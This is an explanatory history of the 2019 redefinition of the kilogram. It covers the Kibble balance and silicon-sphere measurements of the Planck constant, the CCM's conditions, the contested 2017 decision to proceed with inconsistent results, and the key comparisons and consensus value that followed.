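Before 2019, researchers weighed the sphere against calibrated cylinders and solved this for h. They often reported the result as the Avogadro constant, N_A, the number of atoms or molecules in a mole. Richard et al. note that converting between N_A and h adds negligible uncertainty, so results from the two methods can go on the same graph. In 2011 the best silicon result had a standard uncertainty of 3 parts in 10⁸, or 30 µg in a kilogram. Azuma, Barat and colleagues then removed metal contamination from the spheres, reshaped them, and reduced the uncertainty to 20 µg (*Improved measurement results for the Avogadro constant using a 28Si-enriched crystal*, 2015).

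### Why a second method counts for more than a second run

Repeating an experiment averages out its random errors but leaves any mistake built into the apparatus. The National Physical Laboratory published its first result from its second Kibble balance in 2007. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2012), a possible error in the weighing mode that nobody had recognised before came to light in the week before staff were due to dismantle the balance. Any number of earlier runs would have included it. (CODATA, the Committee on Data for Science and Technology, combines measurements of physical constants into recommended values.)

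Comparing balances between laboratories can reveal a bad magnet or a misaligned coil, but every Kibble balance relies on the same theory of the two quantum effects. In *Stepwise redefinition of the SI base units*, Issaev, Kononogov and Khruschov (2012) pointed out that nobody had strictly proved that theory, and wrote down small corrections it might need. If the theory did need correcting, all the balances would be wrong by the same proportion and would still agree with one another, much as cylinders of one alloy could all lose mass together. The silicon method doesn't use either effect. The two methods could give the same wrong value of h only if an error in the silicon method, such as in the diameter of the sphere, matched an unrelated error in the balances in size and direction.

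In 2012 the disagreements were large. *The proposed new SI* (Schwartz and Borys, 2012) compared the three most precise results. NIST's balance had an uncertainty equivalent to 36 µg in a kilogram, the silicon spheres 30 µg, and a balance at Canada's National Research Council 65 µg. The silicon result differed from NIST's by 170 µg, about 3.6 times their combined uncertainty. The Canadian balance, the British one rebuilt in Ottawa, differed from NIST's by 260 µg. The two balances alone would have given little reason to trust one over the other. The silicon result was within 100 µg of the Canadian one, which made NIST's more likely to be wrong but didn't prove it.

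The two methods were not completely independent. Both used masses calibrated against the prototype through the BIPM's working standards, so an error in those standards would have shifted both values of h equally, and comparing the methods could not have revealed it. Laboratories also knew each other's results, and people look harder for errors when results disagree.

### The proposal to redefine at once

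In 1995 the CGPM repeated the CIPM's call for work towards a definition based on constants. Its next resolution, *The definition of the kilogram* (1999), asked national laboratories to refine their experiments. One reason it gave was that having more than one method was desirable. It set no limit on uncertainty and no date.

Six years later Mills, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Redefinition of the Kilogram*, proposed redefining the kilogram immediately by fixing either h or N_A, which would greatly reduce the uncertainty of many other constants. The prototype's mass would then have to be measured, but people would keep using a "conventional value" for it so that weights around the world stayed uniform. The two methods still disagreed by nearly one part in a million, or 1 mg in a kilogram. Mills and colleagues thought that even an error of that size would be easier to deal with after the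 redefinition.

The mass committee of EUROMET, the association of European measurement institutes, replied in March 2005 by listing the effects of a 1 mg change. Laboratories would have to update the values of all their most accurate weights overnight. They would also have to replace most weights of class E1, the best commercial grade, because the permitted error for a 1 kg weight of that class is only 0.5 mg. Density tables would need changing, and every instrument that measures force, torque or pressure would need checking. The committee wanted to wait for at least three independent experiments with consistent results and uncertainties of a few parts in 10⁸. It also wanted the new kilogram to be within 20 µg of the prototype.

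The CCM, in *Conditions for a new definition of the kilogram* (2005), also wanted to wait. It asked for an uncertainty of no more than 20 µg at one kilogram in the best experiment, enough independent results of the required quality, and no significant unresolved discrepancies between them. It warned that a conventional value for the prototype could have undesirable consequences. That October the CIPM, in *Preparative steps towards new definitions of the kilogram* (2005), approved in principle the preparation of new definitions and asked its expert committees to identify the conditions to meet first.

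### No jump in the value of existing weights

These objections rest on the need for continuity. A weight certified as 1 kg the day before the change should still be 1 kg the day after, within measurement uncertainty. The CGPM therefore had to fix h at the value that experiments measured in terms of the prototype. If it had chosen a value one part in ten million too high, every mass that a laboratory worked out from h would have been too high in the same proportion, and an accurate 1 kg weight would have measured 1 kg plus 100 µg.

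According to the CGPM's *On the possible future revision of the International System of Units* (2011), the prototype's mass would still be 1 kg on the day of the change, but with the same relative uncertainty as h, and laboratories would have to measure it from then on. Because continuity required the new kilogram to match the prototype at the changeover, the new definition would not correct for any mass the prototype had lost since 1889.

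Among users, those who make, certify and check accurate weights had the most to lose. CECIP, the association of European weighing-instrument makers, represented 700 manufacturers with 50,000 employees. In May 2012 it asked for a guarantee that the kilogram would not jump by more than 4 parts in 10⁸, the smallest uncertainty that accredited laboratories put on certificates. It saw no practical need for a change and worried that countries might return to national systems if the international one attracted bad publicity. It also disliked defining the kilogram by a constant that even well-educated people had barely heard of.

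The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), which deals with measurements regulated by law, was more favourable. Schwartz, Richard and colleagues (2012) reported in *The proposed new SI and consequences for legal metrology* that OIML members would accept a new kilogram only if the CCM's conditions were met, and that they could tolerate slightly larger uncertainties in exchange for better long-term stability. One OIML technical committee rejected any conventional kilogram alongside the official one, because it would separate everyday weighing from the official unit.

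CECIP, Schwartz and Borys, and the OIML group all stated, in almost the same words, that the old definition had worked without problems, so they were probably repeating one argument rather than reaching it independently. The argument was still reasonable, because the 35 µg offset in the BIPM's working standards, discovered two years later, was smaller than the uncertainty on most of the certificates concerned. But that also means users could not have noticed the offset themselves.

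Schwartz and Borys gave another reason to wait. CODATA's recommended value of h had moved by about one part in ten million within four years, twice the drift attributed to the prototype over a century. Fixing h would not have made the experiments more accurate, so as laboratories corrected their errors, the masses they assigned to weights would have changed, invalidating the old certificates.

### Who set which condition

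The CGPM never put numbers on its requirements. In *On the possible redefinition of certain base units* (2007), it asked for a formal proposal by 2011 if the experimental results were "satisfactory" and users' needs were met. It also asked for written instructions for realising each new unit, known as a *mise en pratique*. In its 2011 resolution, the CGPM noted the CIPM's intention to fix h but recorded that not all of its 2007 requirements had been met. Schwartz and colleagues trace a demand for agreement within "some parts" in 10⁸ to the 1999 resolution, but that resolution contains no such figure.

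The numbers came from the CCM, which revised its 2005 list in *Considerations on a new definition of the kilogram* (2010) and again in *On a new definition of the kilogram* (2013). In the table, 1 part in 10⁸ is 10 µg in a kilogram.

| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of experiments | A "sufficient number" with the required uncertainty | At least three, including both methods, each within 5 parts in 10⁸ | Same as 2010 |
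| Best experiment | Within 2 parts in 10⁸ | Within 2 parts in 10⁸ | Within 2 parts in 10⁸ |
| Agreement | No significant unresolved discrepancies | Consistent at the 95% level | Consistent, with no level given |
| Link to the prototype | Not a condition | Confirmed for the BIPM's prototypes | Comparison as direct as possible, including the masses used in the experiments |
| Procedures | Instructions recommended, but not a condition | Not a condition | Tested in advance |

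Issaev and colleagues considered the 2010 conditions less strict than the earlier ones. In 2005 the CCM had wanted a sufficient number of results with the required uncertainty, and the only uncertainty it specified was 2 parts in 10⁸. From 2010 only one result had to reach that level, and the others could have uncertainties of up to 5 parts in 10⁸. The 2010 conditions had to be met before the redefinition itself, while the 2013 conditions had to be met before the CIPM asked CODATA to calculate the final value of h.

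### The reasons for the four conditions of 2013

Richard (2015), in *The redefinition of the SI in 2018 and the present status*, labels the four conditions consistency, uncertainty, traceability and validation. He explains that consistency requires enough redundancy. If two results conflict, nobody can tell which is wrong, but a third may settle it. Requiring both methods guards against an error shared by all the balances or by all the silicon measurements.

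But the minimum was a fairly weak check. Suppose one experiment had an uncertainty of 20 µg and two others had 50 µg each. The first would have about three-quarters of the weight in a weighted average. Its result would have to differ from one of the others by about 105 µg before the two disagreed at the 95% level, so an error of 50 µg in that result could easily go unnoticed.

The second condition, precision, protected the chain of calibrations from national laboratories down to commercial weights. Each step adds uncertainty, so the first must be much more precise than the last. Laboratories accredited to calibrate class E1 weights keep standards with uncertainties of 25 to 50 µg in a kilogram. According to Schwartz and colleagues, if the CCM's conditions were not met, national institutes could no longer supply standards that good, and the accredited laboratories might have to stop calibrating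 E1 weights. Even if the conditions were met, the uncertainty of the national institutes' calibrations could double. The CCM wanted laboratories to be able to realise the kilogram to within 20 µg after the change.

The third condition, traceability to the prototype, was necessary for continuity. Each experiment measured h against a mass that the laboratory took to be a kilogram, so any error in calibrating that mass passed directly into the value of h. The offset the BIPM found in 2014 was 3.5 parts in 10⁸, more than the limit for the best experiment. Checking the first two conditions would not have revealed it, because both methods depended on the same calibrations. At the beginning of 2015 the national institutes measuring h received new calibrations for their prototypes, and Richard's comparison of the results includes the corrections.

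The fourth condition required validated procedures for realising and distributing the new kilogram. An experiment that measures h well can still calibrate weights poorly, for example because the object changes mass when it moves from a vacuum into air. The CCM therefore planned a trial in 2016 under the rules by which national institutes recognise each other's certificates. Each participant would calibrate a platinum-iridium cylinder as directly as possible with its own Kibble balance or silicon sphere, calibrate two stainless-steel weights in air, and then have them compared with everyone else's. Participation required an uncertainty below 200 µg in a kilogram, ten times the limit for the best measurement of h.

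### Dropping the 95% level

At a workshop in November 2012, participants pointed out that the phrase about the 95% level in the 2010 conditions was ambiguous, and they agreed that the CCM should reconsider it. The version adopted three months later required "consistent values" and gave no level.

The old wording could mean that the results should pass a chi-squared test as a group, or that every pair should agree. The three post-2019 determinations in the earlier chi-squared example narrowly pass the first test but fail the second, because two of them differ by 31.2 µg, about 2.3 times their combined uncertainty. A pair fails at the 95% level when that ratio exceeds 1.96.

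The CCM could have removed the ambiguity by choosing one of these tests, but it dropped the level and left itself to judge consistency once the results were in. Richard acknowledged in 2015 that whether the results were consistent depended on the method used to check them, and that the CCM would have to decide. He reported that most members would be reassured by a chi-squared value well within the range that chance makes likely, but this set no cutoff. The lack of a cutoff mattered in 2017, when the committee had to decide what to do with results that did not agree.

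### The critics and the postponement of 2014

Some scientists doubted that the change was urgent or that h was the right constant to fix. Hill and colleagues, who were not metrologists, agreed with the head of the BIPM's mass section, whom they quote as saying "It's not yet urgent." If the definition had to change, they wanted to define the kilogram as the mass of a fixed number of carbon-12 atoms. Students could understand that definition more easily, and Hill and colleagues thought it would be more neutral between the two methods. Its greater neutrality is doubtful, because a measurement of h is also a measurement of N_A. As Richard et al. explain, the choice of constant made no practical difference to mass measurement, but specialists in electrical measurement argued hard for h because it would improve their own units.

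Hill and colleagues were less strict about continuity than the weighing industry. They saw no justification for requiring a new definition to fall within one or two standard uncertainties of the recommended value, because the uncertainties were themselves unreliable. After finding major discrepancies in its 2006 data, CODATA had multiplied the uncertainties of five results by 2.325, which brought the disagreements well below two standard uncertainties. This adjustment is a good reason to be careful with any consistency test, though it could equally be a reason to wait for better experiments.

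Issaev and colleagues, at a measurement institute in Moscow, accepted a new definition of the kilogram but called fixing h premature. They wanted laboratories first to build a quantum standard for electric current and use it to test the theory on which Kibble balances rely. Until then, they wanted to fix N_A and keep the existing molar mass of carbon-12. Close agreement between a silicon measurement and the balances would also test the theory, but in 2012 the results disagreed too much to provide that test.

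The CGPM did not adopt the change when it met in November 2014. Its *On the future revision of the International System of Units, the SI* (2014) acknowledges significant progress but describes the data as not yet "sufficiently robust". The resolution calls for the remaining work to be finished in time for the next meeting, provided that the amount of data, their uncertainties and their consistency were "deemed satisfactory". It doesn't specify who would judge this or by what test.

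The postponement can't have surprised the CCM, which had planned since 2013 to redefine the kilogram in 2018. Canada's balance had already reached an uncertainty below 20 µg in 2014, and the silicon spheres reached 20 µg the following year. *Reforming the international system of units* (2016) still listed full reconciliation of the two methods as work to be done. The CIPM set a deadline of 1 July 2017 for journals to accept new results that would count towards the final value of h.

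## The 2017 decision to go ahead with inconsistent results

The CCM met at the BIPM on 18 and 19 May 2017, six weeks before the deadline for new data, to decide whether the experiments satisfied the conditions it had set in 2013. It already had a draft recommendation, written two months earlier on the assumption that the results would agree. Laboratories then published new values of the Planck constant that did not agree, so the draft had to be revised the day before the meeting. The minutes, in the BIPM's *Report of the 16th meeting* (2017), name almost every speaker, so readers can see who held which view.

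### Precise results that disagreed

By 2017, the experiments were precise enough to redefine the kilogram. Canada's Kibble balance had reached an uncertainty of 9 parts in 10⁹, or 9 µg in a kilogram, less than half the 20 µg that the CCM required of the best experiment. *Report on the Meeting of the CODATA Task Group on Fundamental Constants* (Wood and Pachucki, 2017) gives uncertainties of 13 µg for NIST's newest balance and 12 µg for a measurement on a new silicon-28 crystal belonging to the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national measurement institute. Alan Steele, from the Canadian laboratory, told the meeting that a weighted average of the results would have an uncertainty of 6 µg, half the uncertainty of the value CODATA had recommended in 2014.

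Lars Nielsen, of the Danish metrology institute, checked the results against the conditions. Three experiments had to have uncertainties below 50 µg, and eight did. Together they failed the chi-squared test, with a p-value of 2.2%. If the stated uncertainties were right, chance would produce that much scatter only about once in 45 tries.

But two of the eight results came from the Canadian laboratory, two from NIST and four from silicon spheres. Results that share equipment or samples also share errors, so they tend to agree and can make a set look more consistent than it is. Nielsen therefore took one result from each of three independent experiments: the Canadian balance, NIST's balance and PTB's new crystal. These three failed the consistency test at the 0.15% level, which means that chance alone would produce a disagreement this large about once in 670 tries.

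The disagreement was within each method rather than between the two. Enrico Massa, of the Italian institute, pointed out that two balances using the same physics gave different values, and so did silicon from different crystals. An error in the theory of quantum effects would have shifted both balances equally, so it could not explain the gap between them. The cause was more likely to be in particular instruments and crystals. In September, Wood and Pachucki reported that the cause of the new crystal's high value was still not obvious. The CODATA group had discussed the surface layers, carbon impurities and the measurement of the lattice spacing.

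### Three ways to make the results agree

Nielsen presented three remedies, with different effects on the two conditions about precision.

| | Drop the new silicon result | Widen all uncertainties by 1.53 | Keep three independent results and widen by 2.55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results more than two standard uncertainties from the average | None | The new silicon result, at 2.2 | None |
| Three experiments within 50 µg? | Yes | Yes, with one older NIST result now over the limit | Yes |
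| One experiment within 20 µg? | Yes | Yes, two results | No, the best is 23 µg |

Dropping the new silicon result would have satisfied both conditions, but it was hard to justify. PTB and the Japanese institute trusted that result more than the earlier silicon results, and CODATA does not normally exclude data for disagreeing with other data. A consistency test also loses most of its value if a committee can remove whichever result makes it fail.

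The factors 1.53 and 2.55 are Birge ratios, defined as √(χ²/ν), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. Multiplying every uncertainty by this ratio brings χ² down to ν, the value expected from chance alone. For three results ν is 2, and a level of 0.15% corresponds to a χ² of about 13, so the ratio is √(13/2), or 2.55.

Antonio Possolo, of NIST, objected that the results could be made consistent with less widening of their uncertainties. Multiplying the uncertainties by √(13/5.99), about 1.47, would bring the χ² of 13 down to the usual cutoff of 5.99. The Canadian result would then have an uncertainty of 13 µg, within the 20 µg limit. Whether the three independent results could be both consistent and precise enough therefore depended on the choice of test, which the CCM had left open in 2013 when it dropped the 95% level. Nielsen preferred the larger factor because with a smaller one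 the laboratories would still disagree about the masses of actual weights after the redefinition.

He also thought that the three widened results were better evidence than the conditions had demanded. Their average would have an uncertainty of 17 µg, about the same as the minimum that the conditions allowed, but it would depend much less on a single experiment. He concluded that the two conditions were not strictly met without an adjustment, but that the conditions as a whole had been met "in spirit".

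Michael Borys, of PTB, raised a different problem with the stated precision. Some laboratories had pooled measurements made over several years. Wood and Pachucki describe the Canadian result as a summary of seven determinations over three years. A laboratory calibrating a customer's weight can't wait that long, so its uncertainty for that calibration could be larger than the uncertainty that had satisfied the condition. Philippe Richard, the CCM's president, answered that in practice laboratories would have to use a consensus value, as intended.

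### The 2016 pilot study

For the condition about procedures, the CCM relied on its pilot study, the trial it had planned for 2016. *Report on CCM Pilot Study CCM.R-kg-P1* (Stock, Barat and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. Institutes in France, the United States and Canada used Kibble balances, while those in Japan and Germany used silicon spheres. As planned, each calibrated a platinum-iridium cylinder, in a vacuum except in France, and two steel weights in air. All five calculated the standards' masses from the 2014 value of h. Staff then carried the standards by hand to the BIPM. Between May and July 2016, the BIPM compared them with one another and with working standards traceable to the prototype.

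The results agreed well. Stock (2017) reported in *CCM Pilot Study of future realizations of the kilogram* that four of the institutes were within 30 µg of the weighted average for the vacuum calibrations. The French value was 204 µg low, but its uncertainty was 140 µg. The average matched the BIPM's calibration from the prototype to within 1 µg, and to within 4.5 µg for the steel weights. Stock concluded that the study met both precision conditions and, in the opinion of the BIPM, which organised it, validated the procedures.

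Andrea Peruzzi, of the Dutch institute, asked how the agreement could be so good. Nielsen replied that the participants had in effect already known what the results would be. Steele disagreed and described how rigorously his laboratory had produced its data.

The protocol gives Nielsen's remark some basis. To detect changes during transport, each institute also weighed its travelling standards against its national prototype before sending them, so it could compare a conventional value with its own experimental one. People are more likely to look for a mistake when two values disagree. But the results are not suspiciously close. The Birge ratio for the vacuum calibrations was 0.90, which for five institutes means a χ² of about 3.2, compared with an average of 4 expected by chance.

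A larger weakness was that the pilot study did not include the measurements now in dispute. Both silicon laboratories had used spheres from the older material, not PTB's new crystal, and the Japanese group had taken its lattice spacing and atomic mass from earlier work. Horst Bettin of PTB asked for the publication to mention that the situation had changed since 2016, to avoid misleading readers. Stock regarded the results as a snapshot that nobody should revise afterwards. The study did show that laboratories could accurately transfer a mass from a vacuum experiment to an ordinary steel weight, as the condition about procedures required. It gave much weaker support to the claim that the latest values of h agreed.

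### PTB's case for waiting four years

PTB held that the conditions had not been met. Frank Härtig, the head of its mechanics and acoustics division, plotted the recommended values of h over time on the same scale as the masses of the national prototypes. He said that since 1998 the recommended value had changed by the equivalent of 200 µg in a kilogram, four times the drift that had made people distrust the prototype. He proposed delaying the redefinition by four years so that laboratories could investigate this change and the disagreement between their experiments.

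Bettin (2017), in *CCM Working Group on the Realization of the Kilogram*, set out arguments for and against going ahead. The arguments against were that results differed by more than 60 µg, that some experiments were not well understood and that more Kibble balances might provide data. The arguments in favour were that the uncertainties were low, that everyone expected the change and that the differences were tolerable if users received an average.

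Stephan Schlamminger of NIST asked why PTB had not shown the drift earlier, for instance at its own "Round and Ready" workshop in June 2016. Härtig said then that all the criteria for the redefinition were fulfilled, according to *Massenormale der PTB für das neue Kilogramm sind einsatzbereit*, a news item from the Berlin science park Adlershof. He had good reason to change his mind after the inconsistent results of 2017, but the question about the drift was still fair, because most of the movement in h had happened by 2014.

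How much the drift mattered depended on what had caused it. Nielsen calculated an average rise of 12 µg a year since 1998 and considered it significant, even though neighbouring values agreed within their uncertainties. Possolo calculated the average as it would have stood after each measurement published since 1979 and found some oscillation but no significant drift. Carl Williams, of NIST, said that laboratories could now identify the errors in some of the older values and discount them. But when Joachim Ullrich, PTB's president and a member of the CIPM, asked what had been wrong with NIST's previous balance, Williams could only say that NIST suspected the electronics.

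That answer supports PTB's side more than NIST's. If laboratories had found the cause of each past shift, they could have checked that the new experiments were free of it. They could not do this with only a suspicion about the electronics. Borys made the same objection more broadly, saying that at each stage people had thought they knew h, and then an unknown source of uncertainty had turned up.

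### A shared average to protect users

Steele replied that users had already coped with the 35 µg correction to the BIPM's working standards. Härtig accepted a change of 35 µg but not one of 200 µg. The immediate danger for users, though, was that laboratories in different countries would assign different masses to the same weight. Ullrich noted that a discrepancy of 70 µg between participants was close to the 83 µg standard uncertainty allowed for calibrating a 1 kg class E1 weight. A national institute needs an uncertainty about three times smaller than that.

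Steele and Williams proposed that every laboratory correct its results to a consensus value until the experiments agreed. A customer would then get the same kilogram from Ottawa as from Washington, even if one of the balances was wrong. Steele called this a significant compromise for Canada, which had wanted to realise the kilogram on its own. Canada also had the smallest uncertainty of any participant, so it stood to lose the most precision.

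Mark Ballico, of the Australian institute, pointed out that averaging would make calibrations uniform but would neither fix the experiments nor correct an error in the value of h that the CGPM was about to make permanent. Possolo said that the uncertainty in h would not "evaporate" once the value was fixed, but would pass to the mass scale.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. PTB asked whether the evidence met the conditions, and Härtig reminded the meeting that it was supposed to discuss only that. Most of the replies were about whether users would be safe if the change went ahead. A consensus value deals well with the concern about users, but it doesn't make the underlying results more consistent, and laboratories need to correct their results to an average only because those results differ.

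Härtig still thought that industry's needs would not be met and that waiting was better. He said that if the CCM would not wait, it could use a consensus that included all the values.

### Recommendation G1 (2017)

Nielsen, Steele and Härtig were on the team that rewrote the draft. Their text, Recommendation G1 (2017), lists the 2013 conditions as met. It states that the most recent precise results "do not pass the standard chi-squared test of consistency", but that CODATA's value of h should suit even the most demanding applications. It calls on laboratories to use the consensus value until the spread of their results is compatible with their individual uncertainties, and recommends that the CIPM proceed.

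The recommendation reconciles these statements by changing one of the conditions. In 2013 the CCM had required at least three independent experiments to yield "consistent values" of h. The 2017 list keeps the same limits on uncertainty but no longer requires the values to be consistent. The recommendation discloses elsewhere that the values failed a consistency test, but the list does not show that the first condition had originally required consistency.

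The CCM approved the text on the second day. The minutes record no vote. Richard later told the CIPM that the text was a compromise, reached "with a strong minority against", to avoid slowing down the redefinition.

### Widening the uncertainty to 10 parts in 10⁹

CODATA's task group had to combine the measurements into one value for the Planck constant. It included the new results from the Canadian, American and French balances and from both silicon crystals, along with data carried over from 2014, but left out a Chinese result with an uncertainty of 240 µg. The weighted value had an uncertainty of 6 parts in 10⁹, but Wood and Pachucki call the data "somewhat inconsistent". The group widened the uncertainty to 10 parts in 10⁹, which reduced the disagreements to a level it accepted. The value was 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds, 17 parts in 10⁹ higher than in 2014. The BIPM later corrected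 the pilot study's masses for the difference.

The day after the group met, the Consultative Committee for Units (CCU), which advises the CIPM on the whole system of units, began its own meeting. The CCU's *Recommendation U1 (2017)* acknowledges that laboratories were still trying to understand why their results differed, but calls CODATA's values a sufficient foundation for the change.

The CIPM discussed the matter in October (*Proceedings of the 106th meeting*, 2017). It had asked Walter Bich, who led the international working group on measurement uncertainty, for an independent opinion. Bich noticed that the word "consistent" had disappeared from the CCM's list, though he thought other requirements still implied it. He said consistency always depends on the test one chooses. By his test, the data as received had a Birge ratio of 1.92, well above his critical level of 1.24. After CODATA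 multiplied the uncertainties by 1.7, the ratio was 1.12. Two results still had uncertainties below 20 µg and five were below 50 µg, so he concluded that the data met the conditions with that factor applied.

Any set of results will pass a consistency test if the uncertainties are widened enough. Bich's argument has force because the widened uncertainties still met the precision limits that the CCM had set beforehand, but it is weakened by the fact that nobody had set the widening factor or the test in advance. The factors proposed between May and October ranged from about 1.3, which Richard gave the CIPM for the three independent experiments, to Nielsen's 2.55 for three such experiments. At 2.55 the data failed the 20 µg condition. The CIPM nevertheless recorded that the agreed conditions "are now met", without including Nielsen's qualification or mentioning a widening factor.

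Richard then asked the CIPM to move the deadline for data from 1 July to 31 December 2017. Switzerland's institute expected to publish a new Kibble balance result by then, and he thought the extra time might help resolve some of the discrepancies. Other members doubted that six months would be enough, and some pointed out that laboratories had changed their research priorities to meet the original date. A majority voted by show of hands to keep the July deadline.

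### Pavese's criticism and the vote of 2018

Franco Pavese, a retired metrologist from Turin, published the most detailed criticism of the adjustment. In *The New SI and the CODATA recommended values of the fundamental constants* (2015, revised after the 2017 values came out), he argued that h had not settled. The recommended value had risen at every adjustment since 2006, each time by more than the new value's uncertainty. He also counted more mutually inconsistent results in 2017 than in 2014, although CODATA's stated uncertainty had fallen.

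His figures are less alarming when converted to micrograms per kilogram. The value rose by about 90 µg between 2006 and 2010, by another 66 µg up to 2014 and by 17 µg in 2017. The steps were getting much smaller, as one would expect if the experiments were converging on the right value. CODATA's uncertainty fell only from 12 to 10 µg after the widening.

They could also come from what Pavese called the bandwagon effect, in which experimenters are drawn towards a value or an uncertainty they already expect. Nielsen had suggested something similar about the pilot study. The disagreement of 2017 is some evidence against a strong bandwagon effect, since laboratories steering towards the accepted value would be unlikely to have published results 70 µg apart.

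Pavese thought a delay of a couple of years could resolve the inconsistencies and spare laboratories from correcting their results to an average. He also wanted CODATA to drop at least the last digit of h, because the measurements did not justify it. But rounding h to 6.6260702 × 10⁻³⁴ would have moved the kilogram by about 7.5 µg, and CODATA had kept enough digits to avoid such a jump. The journal paper *On the revised SI* (2019) still described the questions about the value of h as unresolved, but the CGPM had voted before it appeared.

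Newell, Cabiati and colleagues (2018) had recommended CODATA's exact values to the CGPM, which met at Versailles that November. Member states voted on the 16th, the last day of the meeting (Analytik News, *Revision of the International System of Units*, 2018). Poland's Central Office of Measures, which sent a delegation, reports in *Adoption of the First Resolution 26. CGPM* that the vote was unanimous. In the resolution, the CGPM (2018) gave the units' long-term stability as one reason for the change. When the new definition took effect on 20 May 2019, the prototype's mass acquired an uncertainty of 10 µg.

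## The kilogram since 2019: key comparisons and the consensus value

Since 20 May 2019, any national institute with a good enough Kibble balance or silicon sphere has in principle been able to realise the kilogram independently. For now, the CCM has asked institutes not to calibrate customers' weights from their own realisations alone, because the 2017 experiments disagreed by up to 70 µg.

*Dissemination of the Kilogram Following Its Redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022) describes the three phases of the changeover. In the first, which lasted until 1 February 2021, institutes kept using mass values from the prototype. Those values stayed the same, but the institutes with the most accurate calibrations had to allow for the prototype's new uncertainty of 10 µg. In the second phase, which is still running, all institutes use the consensus value. In the third, which has no start date,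 each institute with a proven experiment will calibrate weights directly from that experiment.

The consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg, which the CCM chose rather than calculated. The CCM's *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025) explains that 20 µg is typical of a mature experiment and is large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. Canada's Kibble balance can determine a mass to about 12 µg, but a Canadian calibration certificate has to start from the consensus value's uncertainty of 20 µg.

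### How a key comparison works

The BIPM has organised three key comparisons, which began in 2019, 2021 and 2024. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest. The procedure was much like that of the 2016 pilot study, with the same 200 µg limit on uncertainty. An institute also needed a peer-reviewed description of its experiment and could send one or two 1 kg standards of its choice.

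In March and April 2025, BIPM staff measured 468 differences in mass among the travelling standards and the BIPM's own standards. For each travelling standard, they then subtracted the value based on the BIPM's working standards from the institute's value. A negative result means that the institute assigns the standard less mass than the BIPM does, so the institute's kilogram is slightly larger.

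When an institute's weighings before and after the journey differed, the BIPM could not tell when the change had happened, so it corrected for half of the difference. Eleven of the 18 standards changed by no more than about 5 µg. A steel weight from China was a clear outlier, since its result differed by 195 µg from the other Chinese standard's. Neither side found the cause, and they agreed to leave out the steel weight's result.

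The comparison's reference value is the average of the participants' results, weighted by 1/u². The table gives all results in micrograms relative to the BIPM's as-maintained mass unit. China's joule balance is a variant of the Kibble balance.

| Participant | Method | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | Standard uncertainty, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPM | Kibble balance | +6.4 | −39.1 | −17.8 | 36.1 |
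| Canada | Kibble balance | −3.4 | +3.8 | +9.5 | 11.8 |
| United States | Kibble balance | −18.5 | −15.8 | −15.0 | 13.5 |
| France | Kibble balance | | +47.7 | −0.8 | 36.8 |
| Switzerland | Kibble balance | | −41.5 | −51.1 | 54.1 |
| Türkiye | Kibble balance | | −15.2 | −35.9 | 36.7 |
| South Korea | Kibble balance | +53.6 | | | |
| China | Joule balance | −30.5 | +2.0 | −32.2 | 29.3 |
| Germany | Silicon sphere | −39.9 | −46.3 | −18.5 | 13.7 |
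| Japan | Silicon sphere | −16.6 | −8.6 | −21.5 | 21.0 |
| Chinese Taipei | Silicon sphere | | | +4.0 | 37.1 |
| **Reference value** | | **−18.8** | **−15.2** | **−10.7** | **6.4** |

The reference value for 2024 excludes Chinese Taipei's result. Chinese Taipei is not a member state, and its result was not fully independent because it relied on Germany's measurements of the sphere's volume, atomic spacing and average atomic mass.

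### The gap between Canada and Germany

All three sets of results passed the chi-squared test. Chi-squared was 7.8 in 2019, against a limit of 12.6; 8.9 in 2021, against 15.5; and 5.5 in 2024, against 16.9. The 2024 value was also below the stricter rule's limit of 13.2.

In the first two comparisons, however, the two most precise laboratories disagreed. The Canadian and German results were 37 µg apart in 2019 and 50 µg apart in 2021, nearly three times their combined uncertainty. Together they had about 70% of the weight in the 2021 average, so the reference value was mostly determined by two results that could not both be right. The results still passed the test because the other laboratories had large uncertainties and added little to χ².

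Stuart Davidson of Britain's National Physical Laboratory chairs the CCM task group that manages the three phases. In May 2023 he told the committee that uncertainties were improving but agreement was "not getting significantly better" (Davidson (2023), in *Report from the CCM Task Group on the Phases for the Dissemination*). His group proposed asking institutes to investigate the disagreements directly.

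Germany's PTB then found an error in how it measured the thin oxide layer on its spheres. It uses X-ray fluorescence, and its software had overestimated the background from scattered X-rays, so it had measured too little oxygen. With a better model, the surface layers came out about 14 µg heavier, and a related correction to the volume added 1 µg. PTB concluded from old data that the error had affected its 2019 and 2021 results in a similar way.

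By 2024 the gap had shrunk to 28 µg, about one and a half times the combined uncertainty of 18 µg. Germany's laboratory had found and corrected a specific error, but the 15 µg correction accounts for only part of the change. Germany's result rose by 28 µg between 2021 and 2024, while Canada's rose by 6 µg, which offset part of the narrowing. If the 2021 result had included the same correction, the gap would have been about 35 µg, so the further improvement to 28 µg could easily be chance.

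PTB's two travelling standards, a cylinder and a sphere, gave results 14.5 µg apart in 2024. Similar differences appeared in both earlier comparisons, and nobody has explained them. PTB and the Japanese institute measured the same silicon sphere and agreed closely on its volume and surface. Their comparison could not check the spacing of the atoms, because both rely on the Italian institute's measurements of it. According to the CCM's *Report of the 20th meeting* (2025), Davidson called this dependence a potential single point of failure for every silicon realisation. The Italian institute and PTB plan to measure the spacing again with new equipment.

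NIST had halved its uncertainty, from 27 to 13.5 µg, mainly by reducing its allowance for unexplained scatter. In 2024 Canada had about 29% of the weight in the average, and NIST and PTB had about 22% each, so the reference value no longer depended mainly on two laboratories.

### From −2 to −12 micrograms

The consensus value is the unweighted average of the last three results. When the CCM introduced it, there had been only one key comparison, so the 2014 weighing of the prototype and the 2016 pilot study supplied the other two results. All figures are again in micrograms relative to the as-maintained unit.

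| In force from | Results averaged | Average | Value adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 February 2021 | 0 (2014), +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019) | −2.1 | −2 |
| 1 March 2023 | +12.4 (2016), −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021) | −7.2 | −7 |
| 1 March 2026 | −18.8 (2019), −15.2 (2021), −10.7 (2024) | −14.9 | −12 |

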